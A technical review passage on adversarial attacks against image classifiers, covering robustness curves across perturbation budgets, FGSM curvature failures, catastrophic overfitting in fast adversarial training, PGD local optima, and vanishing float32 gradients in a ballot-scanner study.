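Some reversals involve much larger gaps. At the usual ℓ2 budget, a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had a robust accuracy of about 70%, while one trained against three norms at once had 59%. The second model was more robust at larger budgets. On ImageNet, a model with 45% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 became more robust than one with 54% as the budget grew. This was the only observed ℓ∞ pair whose order changed solely beyond the usual budget, so much of the change in ranking on ImageNet probably happens at smaller budgets.

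Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing a budget by comparing the areas under the curves. An image with distance d(x) contributes to the curve's height from 0 up to d(x), so the area is the average distance over all test images. They divide it by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the most robust real model on each image. The two CIFAR-10 models then score 59.5% and 60.4%, although they differ by 11 points at the usual budget. But an average can hide the difference that matters to a particular user. Someone who expects only faint perturbations should still prefer the model that does better at small budgets.

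All these curves are upper bounds, so a crossing could arise partly because the attack searched one model better than the other. Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which they acknowledge can't fairly test a defence that hides its gradients. In one of their comparisons, a model's curve after a short search was already below another model's curve after a search three times as long. More computation can lower a minimum-norm curve but never raise it, so searching the first model longer could only have widened the gap.

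### A curve that barely moves

A flat curve is consistent with nesting, but one that stays flat over a wide range of budgets needs an explanation. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven networks on four sets of medical images: tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They used seven attacks and five ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The table shows the range of average success rates across those budgets.

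| Type of network | Attack computed on the target itself | Attack transferred from another network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four convolutional networks | 93.1–94.1% | 75.5–79.0% |
| Three vision transformers | 99.5–100% | 91.4–92.8% |

The perturbation budget grew 16-fold, but no average success rate rose by more than 3.5 percentage points. Over all 3,500 combinations of settings, the correlation between success and the ℓ2 size of the perturbation was only 0.03. Curl and colleagues concluded that the decoupling of success and size is a fundamental feature of their relationship.

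Their method allows a simpler explanation. The networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and Curl and colleagues did not train them further on the medical images. They also counted every image that a network got wrong after the perturbation as a success, whether or not the network had been right before. If e is the share of images that a network gets wrong without any attack, and s(ε) is the success rate on the rest, the counted rate is

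counted rate = e + (1 − e) · s(ε)

as long as the attack doesn't correct any mistakes. A large e compresses all the variation in s(ε) into a narrow range near the top. If e were 75%, for example, the rise from 75.5% to 79.0% for transferred attacks on convolutional networks would mean that the true success rate rose from 2% to 16%.

An e of that size is plausible because a network that has never learned the classes can do little better than guess. With five, seven or nine equally common classes, as in three of the four datasets, guessing is wrong 80%, 86% or 89% of the time. If the networks kept their original 1,000 ImageNet outputs, they would almost always have been wrong.

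Curl and colleagues don't report accuracy on unaltered images, so e is unknown, but some of their other results also suggest that it is high. The six transferred attacks that each used a single surrogate had average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, although some were designed to transfer better. One would expect such similar rates if most of the counted successes had nothing to do with the attack. The vision transformers also had a success rate of 100% on chest X-rays, even for transferred attacks and with budgets as small as 2/255 included in the average. The simplest explanation would be that these networks were wrong on every image before the attack.

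The seventh attack combined gradients from several networks and reached 92.3% in the transfer setting. It is a weak counterexample because it used all the surrogates in the same family, and those networks were also the targets.

Mistakes made without an attack can't account for all of the counted successes. On chest X-rays, the convolutional networks had a counted success rate of 79.6% when the attacker used the target's own gradients and 52.8% when the attack came from another network. If the attacks corrected no mistakes, e was at most 52.8%, and the attacks must have caused the remaining 27 points.

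For attacks on the target itself, the curve may also be flat because it starts at too large a budget to show most of the rise in success. Its smallest budget is about 13 times the one that cut the accuracy of Brendel and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network to 37%.

The flat curve is therefore poor evidence that size and success are unrelated. Curl and colleagues have better support for their recommendation to report perturbation size along with the success rate, since two attacks with equal success can alter an image by very different amounts. Running the same networks on the unaltered images would show how many of the counted successes were already present at ε = 0.

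## Why can one large step along the gradient miss?

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount. This step is the best one only if the loss is linear across its whole length. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so the first gradient becomes a worse guide as the step gets longer.

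### How curvature overtakes the gradient

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original image, and let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which gradient entry i changes as pixel value j increases. The second-order expansion of the loss is

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

FGSM ignores the last term and picks the δ that makes gᵀδ as large as possible. Write its step as δ = t·p, where p = sign(g) and t is the ℓ∞ size. Since gᵀp is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, ‖g‖₁, the expansion becomes

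L(x + tp, y) ≈ L(x, y) + t‖g‖₁ − ½κt², with κ = −pᵀHp

The number κ measures how sharply the loss bends downwards along the step. Doubling the step doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term. If κ is positive, the slope ‖g‖₁ − κt reaches zero at

t* = ‖g‖₁ / κ

Increasing the step length beyond t* lowers the loss, which returns to its starting value at 2t*. If κ is zero or negative, the full step raises the loss most in this direction.

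In an invented example, the loss first rises by 0.3 per brightness level and κ is 0.05, so t* is 6 levels.

| Step (levels) | Linear term | Curvature term | Change in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 3.6 | −3.6 | 0 |

An attacker with a budget of 12 levels gains nothing from the full step, but would gain 0.9 by stopping halfway. The margin can also reverse direction partway through the step, as in the earlier example, where it became negative and then positive again.

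Curvature can also make the direction of the step wrong. After a step of length t, the gradient is roughly g + tHp, and some of its entries may have changed sign. FGSM moves a pixel value by the full budget even if its gradient entry is barely above zero, so a small change in the gradient can make that move lower the loss. A full step may therefore raise the loss and still fail, when a different combination of signs would have raised it much more. Iterative attacks recompute the gradient after each short step, so they can correct both kinds of error.

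The expansion is only a rough model of networks built from ReLU units, whose logits consist of linear pieces joined at creases. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested whether the expansion's main prediction still holds for them. They took perturbations that changed every value by 8/255 and set varying fractions of the changes to zero, which reduced the ℓ2 length but kept the ℓ∞ size the same. They then compared the true loss with the linear prediction on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The error depended strongly on the ℓ2 length, as the squared term implies, and was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones.

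### One step against many on ImageNet

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compared FGSM with the iterative method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the tested networks classified correctly. The table gives success rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 16 levels, with each attack computed on the network it was used against.

| Network | FGSM | Iterative method, 10 steps |
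| --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% |

For Inception v3, every photograph had an adversarial example within the budget, but the single step failed to find one for 27.7% of the photographs.

They then varied the budget on Inception v3 from 1 to 40 levels. The iterative method used a step size of one level and took more steps as the budget grew. Its success rate soon reached 100%, while FGSM's fell once the perturbation became large, although FGSM's success against a different network kept rising. The fall on Inception v3 was another case of the search failing to find adversarial examples that existed within the budget.

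Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to the assumption of linearity, which fits the expansion. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from overshooting and how much from a poor direction. They could have separated the two by trying shorter steps along the same gradient, because if a shorter step worked where the full step failed, the full step was too long.

### Networks trained to resist a single step

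The weakness of FGSM also matters for defence, because FGSM is a fast way to generate training examples. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) reports that training took 3.2 hours with one-step attacks and 11.1 hours with seven-step PGD. But one-step training can end in the collapse that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw, where the network still resists FGSM but no longer resists PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in 2020.

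Kim and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255, using a version of FGSM that starts from a random point. After 200 epochs (passes through the training data), the networks' average accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM, higher than the 84.5% on ordinary test images, but it was 0.1% under 50-step PGD.

Kim and colleagues blame decision-boundary distortion, in which a network trained only on full-length steps still makes errors at shorter ones. To measure it, they took images that the network classified correctly both before and after a full FGSM step, and tested 100 points along each step. They defined distortion as the share of these images for which some shorter step fooled the network. Distortion first appeared in epoch 22, when accuracy under PGD collapsed. It disappeared between epochs 45 and 72 and robustness recovered, but then distortion returned and robustness fell again,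 both for good. Two networks trained on multi-step attacks showed no distortion at any stage.

FGSM is exact when the gradient is constant throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead measure how close a network is to this condition, using the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In one CIFAR-10 run at 8/255, this gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

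The collapse doesn't require a deep network. It also occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One of the filters had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

The budget at which training collapses depends on the training setup. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 30 epochs, while Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 with a different learning-rate schedule. For each network in the table, the budget was the same in training and testing.

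| One-step attack used in training | Step size | Epochs | Largest budget without collapse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | ε | 30 | 6/255 |
| FGSM | ε | 200 | 5/255 |
| FGSM from a random start | 1.25ε | 30 | 9/255 |
| FGSM from a random start | ε | 200 | 8/255 |
| FGSM from a random start, without projection | ε | 200 | 11/255 |

Shortening the training step while keeping the test budget at 8/255 also helps. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that FGSM training with a step of 5/255 ended with 36.4% accuracy under PGD, while a step of 6/255 ended with 0.1%. However, with a short step, the network never trains on the largest perturbations allowed at test time.

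Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start works for the same reason. After projection, the random-start method with a step of 10/255 produces perturbations with about the same average ℓ2 length as a plain step of 7/255. Training with that plain step gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a full step of 8/255. These figures come from early stopping, which keeps a version of the network from before any collapse. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with a step of 7/255 for all 200 epochs, accuracy ended at 0.03%, so a slightly shorter step may only delay the collapse.

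These thresholds can differ on other data. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and at 6/255 the random-start version collapsed while plain FGSM did not. They did not repeat these compute-intensive runs enough times to know whether the reversal was due to chance.

### Is the step too long, or is its direction wrong?

The two accounts overlap because a loss that rises and falls along a step isn't linear, so distortion always implies nonlinearity. The reverse isn't true, because the gradient can turn away from the original direction without leaving a pocket of errors along it. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the step's fixed size, not its direction. If nonlinearity is the problem, the direction can fail as well.

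Both explanations led to remedies that work, so the remedies' success doesn't show which explanation is right. Kim and colleagues test a few points along each step and train on the first one that fools the network. With three points, training took 3.9 hours and accuracy under PGD was 33.9%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, keeps the full step and penalises the network when nearby gradients point in different directions. It prevented collapse even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

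The order of events favours the loss of linearity as the explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed a run just before its collapse and tested it at intervals within each epoch. While accuracy under PGD was falling to zero, FGSM steps of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full length all became less effective by about the same amount. The FGSM direction had stopped working at every length they tested. The 20% step became the most damaging only later, as a new decision boundary formed near the image. The DeepFool collapse described earlier happened without this kind of boundary distortion.

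In another experiment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training only on full-size perturbations is enough to cause the failure. They changed ten-step PGD training so that the final perturbation moved every pixel value up or down by exactly 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. The network did not collapse, presumably because PGD had searched for a good combination of signs.

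Length alone doesn't explain the benefit of a random start. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli stretched random-start perturbations to the same ℓ2 length as full FGSM steps of 8/255. Training did not collapse when the step size before stretching was at most three-quarters of the budget, although training with plain FGSM perturbations of the same length did. The stretched perturbations pointed further from the gradient's signs and closer to the random start. This is compatible with the broader linearity account, since the linear prediction is more accurate in random directions.

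Step length still matters, but the right length differs between images. When Kim and colleagues gave every image the average length their method was using at that stage of training, the network still collapsed. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* found that training collapsed at a smaller step size on images with large gradients than on images with small gradients.

Based on these experiments, loss of linearity is the better general explanation, and distortion is one form it takes after FGSM training. The experiments don't show why training makes the network lose linearity. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested three proposed causes, including too little variety in the perturbations, and concluded that none was sufficient.

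### One-step training in 2025 and 2026

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, use the second-order expansion to choose the step size during training. Let g′ be the gradient after a trial step of size α. Since g′ is roughly g + αHp, the best length can be estimated without computing the Hessian:

t* ≈ α / (1 − pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁)

Training already computes nearly everything needed for g′ when it updates the weights, so the estimate takes little extra compute. The method smooths the estimate over earlier batches, caps the resulting step length at twice the budget, and draws each pixel value's step at random between zero and that length. On CIFAR-10, the length stayed at the cap for nearly the whole run. On PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, the length kept changing, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5%, compared with 0.4% for plain FGSM training and 1.9% for N-FGSM, which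 adds stronger random noise.

Teymourian and colleagues describe collapse as "epsilon overfitting", in which a network resists certain step lengths and fails at others. They took one network trained at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of many lengths, including negative ones that move against the gradient. Its accuracy was low at 2/255 and −6/255 but high at 6/255 and −2/255. They recommend more variety in the perturbations, but their tests support choosing the right length more strongly. Removing the random draws lowered accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST only from 45.6% to 45.4%, whereas removing the calculated step size lowered it to 17.2%.

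Linearity also failed first in their record of one CIFAR-10 run. The agreement between gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found a longer warning period, with the FGSM and PGD directions drifting apart over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed.

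Pan also asks why training doesn't correct the problem. During a collapse at 8/255, a running average of the network's recent weights stayed robust while the current weights did not. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Because the loss changes so little, minimizing it does little to move the weights back. Pan suggests that the weights reach the collapsed state through an unbiased random drift. This explanation is weaker because, as Pan acknowledges, it does not apply to plain FGSM training, which is where the measurements come from.

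The proposed remedy resets the weights to their average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops by more than eight percentage points. Pan combined it with a training loss that penalises differences between the outputs for original and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets enabled did, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%. Only one of those four runs needed any resets, so the evidence for resetting is weak.

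*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had learned to share between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse, like backdoor attacks, as "trigger overfitting". That would help explain why accuracy under FGSM can exceed accuracy on ordinary images. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the network may learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

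You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack unchanged and replace the training loss with an upper bound. If the perturbation changes the logits z by Δz, the bound is

L(z) + Δzᵀ∇L(z) + ¼‖Δz‖₂²

This formula is quadratic in the logits, and the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the logits has a fixed limit. The formula therefore does not limit κ, which measures curvature with respect to the pixels. You and Lee still report that adding the bound to existing fast methods improved robustness and made the loss smoother around the images.

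*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods under the same training conditions and concluded that the best one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the one-step method NuAT reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack after 49 minutes of training, while PGD training reached 44.3% after 116 minutes. But the fast methods used weight averaging, and PGD training with averaging reached 50.5%. A fairer conclusion is that one-step training came close to PGD training in less than half the training time. NuAT's result did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where it reached only 14.4%, against 26.9% for PGD training with averaging.

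A test with a few extra steps can still miss the collapse. In Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. The three-step attack could reach at most 6/255, short of the 8/255 budget, but this alone can't explain the result because collapsed networks are often vulnerable to much smaller perturbations. Pan attributes the result to gradient masking, in which following the gradients for a few steps no longer leads to nearby adversarial examples.

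## How do local optima and vanishing gradients stop attacks that take many steps?

PGD recomputes the gradient after every short step, but each gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current image. The attack stalls when no small move raises the loss, even if an image with a higher loss exists elsewhere within the budget. It also stalls when the computed gradient is zero. Both failures can become more common as the budget grows, and they look the same on a graph of success against budget.

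### Local optima in a larger region

Under an ℓ2 budget, PGD stops at the edge of the permitted region if the gradient points straight outwards, because the projection undoes every further step. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it stops once every pixel value with a nonzero gradient has reached its limit in the direction of that gradient. Inside the region, it stops at a peak of the loss, where the gradient is zero.

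In an invented example, the attacker can change only one pixel value, and the loss has three peaks. The highest is at a change of +4 levels, and any change between +3 and +5 fools the network. Changes at the two lower peaks, +12 and −12, don't fool it. The low points between the peaks are at +8 and −8. With a budget of 6 and short steps, PGD climbs to +4 from every starting point. With a budget of 16, it reaches +4 only from starts between −8 and +8, half of the allowed range. From the other half, it climbs to one of the lower peaks and stays there. The larger budget still includes every change that fools the network, but the chance that one random start succeeds falls from 100% to 50%. With ten random starts, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time.

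*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that a small enough budget removes the problem of local optima in one simple setting. The proof covers a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights, as before training, under an ℓ2 budget. If the budget and the step size α are small enough, PGD very probably ends close to a local optimum on the edge of the allowed region, after a number of steps that grows no faster than 1/α². If the budget is also below a second, smaller threshold, the edge has only one local optimum, so PGD finds the best perturbation within the budget.

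The proof depends on how much the gradient's direction can change within the region. A point on the edge is a local optimum for the attacker only if the gradient there is parallel to the perturbation δ. If all the gradients in the region point in nearly the same direction, every local optimum must lie in nearly the same place. In a larger region the direction can change more, so there can be several separate local optima.

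Deng and colleagues also ran simulations in which they set the budget to a fixed ratio times the typical length of an input. With two-dimensional inputs of scale 0.01, the loss had a single optimum even at a ratio of 10. At larger scales it had many optima, unless the ratio was very small. On MNIST, they started PGD at points that were especially bad for the attacker. PGD escaped these points easily at an input scale of 0.1, even with a ratio of 10, but had difficulty at their largest scale even with a ratio of 0.001.

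A ratio of 10 means a perturbation ten times as long as the input, so these results don't show that faint perturbations are easier to find. The absolute budget matters here because the random weights don't depend on the inputs. Training makes the weights depend on the inputs, and after many epochs of adversarial training, it was much harder for PGD to escape local optima, even with small inputs. The theory explains how a larger region can contain more local optima, but it can't be used to predict the budget at which they start to hinder attacks on a trained network.

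### Do restarts find anything better?

Mądry and colleagues found many local optima of similar quality in trained networks. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and ran it until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the line joining two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

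From this they conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much better optima than PGD. They acknowledged that their restarts could have missed isolated, much higher peaks.

Some defences produce a very different loss landscape. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing pairs an image with its adversarial version, while clean logit pairing uses only unaltered images. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

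*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested these defences with longer steps and more starting points. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ budget of 76.5 levels.

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55 levels, one start | 200 steps of 50 levels, one start | 200 steps of 50 levels, 10,000 starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
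| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The budget never changed, so every fall in accuracy came from a better search. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss on random planes around an image, the loss had many separate peaks for the two logit methods. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a high loss. An attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs did not solve the problem. One run left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy, because an estimated gradient leads to the same local peaks as a computed one.

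On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 16 levels, longer and more numerous steps reduced the accuracy of the logit-squeezing network from 27.0% to 7.0%, and 100 starts reduced it further to 1.7%. Accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6% for an adversarial logit pairing model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

These results are compatible with the tight clusters of final losses that Mądry and colleagues saw, because the training methods differ. But restarts lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points even for the adversarially trained MNIST network. Final losses can be similar on a handful of images even if a rare start crosses the decision boundary on others.

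An attacker can vary the goal of the search as well as its starting point. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, ran a separate search for each wrong class. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 48.8%, from 54.0% under a strong untargeted attack. The accuracy of a network trained with their method, which penalises non-linearity in the loss, fell only from 53.0% to 51.1%. Ranking the two networks by their accuracy under the untargeted attack therefore put them in the wrong order.

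### Steps that are too short or too long

The pixel with three peaks also shows that step size can decide whether an attack succeeds. With a budget of 16, twenty steps of 0.1 from the original value reach only +2, just short of the adversarial range of +3 to +5. Steps of 10 go from 0 to +10, then to the limit at +16, back to +6 and on to −4. After that, the attack alternates between +6 and −4, jumping over the adversarial range each time. Halving the step to 5 then makes it alternate between +6 and +1, but halving again to 2.5 takes it from +6 to +3.5, and the attack succeeds.

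A long step can also help a search escape a local optimum. From a start at +14, short steps stall at the lower peak of +12, while a single step of 10 lands on +4. This may partly explain why Mosbach and colleagues did better with steps of 50 levels. Their shorter attack, with 40 steps of 2.55 levels, could move a pixel value by at most 102 levels, too few to cross the 153 levels between its lower and upper limits.

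Auto-PGD, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, starts with long steps and shortens them when progress stops. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, use the same rule and set it out in detail. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so a budget of 8/255 gives a first step of 16/255. At preset checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

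- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size has not changed either.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image it has found so far. The early steps can therefore explore the whole region and the later ones refine the result, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a step size for each budget.

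Yamamura and colleagues kept this schedule but changed the direction of the steps, mixing earlier directions into the current gradient to make the search more varied. Their attack had a higher success rate than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 defended models when both used five starts. With one start, it did at least as well as Auto-PGD with five on about three-quarters of the models. But the differences were small. On the 17 CIFAR-100 models, its largest lead over Auto-PGD was 1.01 percentage points when both used five starts, and giving Auto-PGD five starts instead of one raised its success rate by at most 0.36 points. Local optima seem to lower a good attack's success rate only slightly on most such models, and far more on models like those trained with logit squeezing.

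### A ballot scanner that seemed to resist larger perturbations

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found a much larger failure on undefended networks. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. In their scenario, the attacker is a printing company that prints bubbles that look empty but are read as votes by the scanner.

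Such an attack doesn't need a high success rate. In an example adapted from theirs, one candidate leads by 45% to 43%, and 12% of voters leave that contest blank. The attacker prints a doctored bubble for the trailing candidate on every ballot, and the scanner misreads one in ten as a vote. The trailing candidate gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots. The scanner also reads two votes on some ballots marked for the leader. If 30% of those voters submit their ballots anyway, those ballots count for neither candidate, and the leader loses 1.35 points. The trailing candidate wins by 44.2% to 43.65%, even though the scanner has a robust accuracy of 90%.

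The images were 40 by 50 pixels. One training set contained only empty and filled bubbles, and a larger one added more than 400,000 artificial borderline marks. Mahmood and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on each set, from a linear model with 2,001 parameters to vision transformers with more than 56 million. None of the classifiers came from a real voting machine.

They attacked 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles with Auto-PGD, using either cross-entropy or a loss based directly on the logits (the network's raw scores). The table gives robust accuracy for three convolutional networks trained with the borderline marks. The small network has three convolutional layers.

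| Network and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, raw scores | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, raw scores | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Small network, cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
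| Small network, raw scores | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The raw-score attack fooled ResNet-20 on all 1,000 bubbles at 4/255, and those adversarial images were still available at every larger budget. With cross-entropy, however, ResNet-20 appears to become more robust as the budget grows, and VGG-16 appears to recover after falling to 0%. A competent search could not produce either result.

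The raw-score loss is a much stronger attack than cross-entropy only where the cross-entropy gradient fails. On VGG-16, the two losses gave almost the same results up to a budget of 64/255, and on the linear model and one of the transformers, they agreed closely at every budget.

The curve for the other training set was even more misleading. A ResNet-20 trained without borderline marks kept 100% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack at every budget, including 255/255, where the attacker can replace the whole image. The raw-score attack also failed on every bubble up to 8/255, but it reduced accuracy to 92.1% at 32/255, 50.0% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255.

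### How a confident network loses its gradient

For two classes, where class 1 is the true one, the gradient of cross-entropy has a simple form:

∇ₓL = p₂ · ∇ₓ(z₂ − z₁)

The first factor in the gradient is the probability of the wrong class, p₂, which becomes tiny when the network is confident. The second is the direction that lowers the margin fastest. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 10⁻³⁰ works as well as an entry of 1. But if p₂ rounds to zero, every entry is zero and the image does not move. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also argues that taking the sign can't repair a gradient that has already vanished.

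Mahmood and colleagues worked through the calculation for one borderline mark on a ResNet-20. Its scores were 49.218 for "mark" and −48.582 for "blank", and softmax first exponentiates them:

exp(49.218) ≈ 2.37 × 10²¹

exp(−48.582) ≈ 7.96 × 10⁻²²

A 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits, so adding the second value to the first changes nothing. The probability of "mark" is then exactly 1. The probability of "blank" should be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, but the smallest number that the 32-bit format stores at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and the computed result was 0. (The format can hold numbers down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ with fewer digits, but some hardware and software replace them with zero.)

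The gradient with respect to the two scores is the probabilities minus the true answer, or (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Backpropagation multiplies this result by the derivatives of every earlier layer, so the gradient at the image is also zero.

A similar-looking mark had scores of 18.516 and −18.059. Its probability of "blank" was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which the format can store easily, so the gradient did not vanish. But rounding can still change the gradient's direction. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of "mark" rounds to 1, so the gradient's entry for that class is zero. The attack then raises the score for "blank" without also lowering the score for "mark", which would be equally useful.

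This zero gradient explains several numbers in the table. Mahmood and colleagues checked whether the largest gradient entry was exactly zero at the first step of a PGD attack. On the small network, it was zero for 498 of 500 filled bubbles and for no empty ones. Under cross-entropy, that network's accuracy stayed near 50% at budgets of 16/255 and above, as expected if the attack never changed the filled bubbles. On ResNet-20, 17.9% of the bubbles had a zero gradient at the first step, and ordinary PGD left accuracy at 16.6% at every budget.

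The rise in accuracy from 16.8% to 64.7% needs a further explanation, because it happened with Auto-PGD and not with ordinary PGD. A likely reason is Auto-PGD's first step of 2ε, which gets longer as the budget grows and may carry an image to a place where the network is even more confident and the gradient vanishes. Results for the single-step FGSM attack support this explanation. FGSM left accuracy at 66.8%, 65.2% and 64.2% for budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, within about two points of Auto-PGD, which suggests that Auto-PGD seldom got beyond its first full-size step. Mahmood and colleagues did not test this by starting with a shorter step.

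Other computing choices can bring a gradient closer to zero. Some Nvidia graphics chips do part of the calculation in a faster number format with fewer digits, although the ballot failure also occurs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Software usually averages the loss over a batch of N images, which divides each image's gradient by N. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes weaker attacks to this averaging. It replaces the average with a sum and repeats the attacks in 16-bit arithmetic to test whether vanishing gradients are responsible.

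### Losses that use the raw scores

These zero gradients are a form of gradient masking. Masking often results from a defence, but the ballot networks developed it through ordinary training on an easy task. Mahmood and colleagues avoided it by maximising z₂ − z₁, the negative of the margin. The gradient of this loss doesn't contain the factor p₂, so it doesn't shrink as the network's confidence grows.

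Carlini and Wagner had already used a loss of this type. A later version, the difference-of-logits ratio, divides the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the loss. With only two classes, there is no third score, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped the division.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, keep cross-entropy but shrink the scores first. They multiply every score by c = t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two highest, and treat c as a constant when computing the gradient. For two classes, the size of the gradient is then proportional to

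(t/Δ) / (1 + eᵗ)

A very small t makes the numerator small, while a large t makes the denominator very large. The best t for two classes is about 1.28. For the ballot mark with a gap of 97.8, using this value changes the scores to roughly 0.64 and −0.64 and the probability of "blank" to 22%.

An earlier version of the method used t = 1. In the two-class case, the best value of t makes the gradient only about 4% larger than t = 1 does, so t = 1 already gives nearly all the benefit of rescaling. Yu and colleagues report that their version is a stronger attack than cross-entropy, the raw-score losses and t = 1 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

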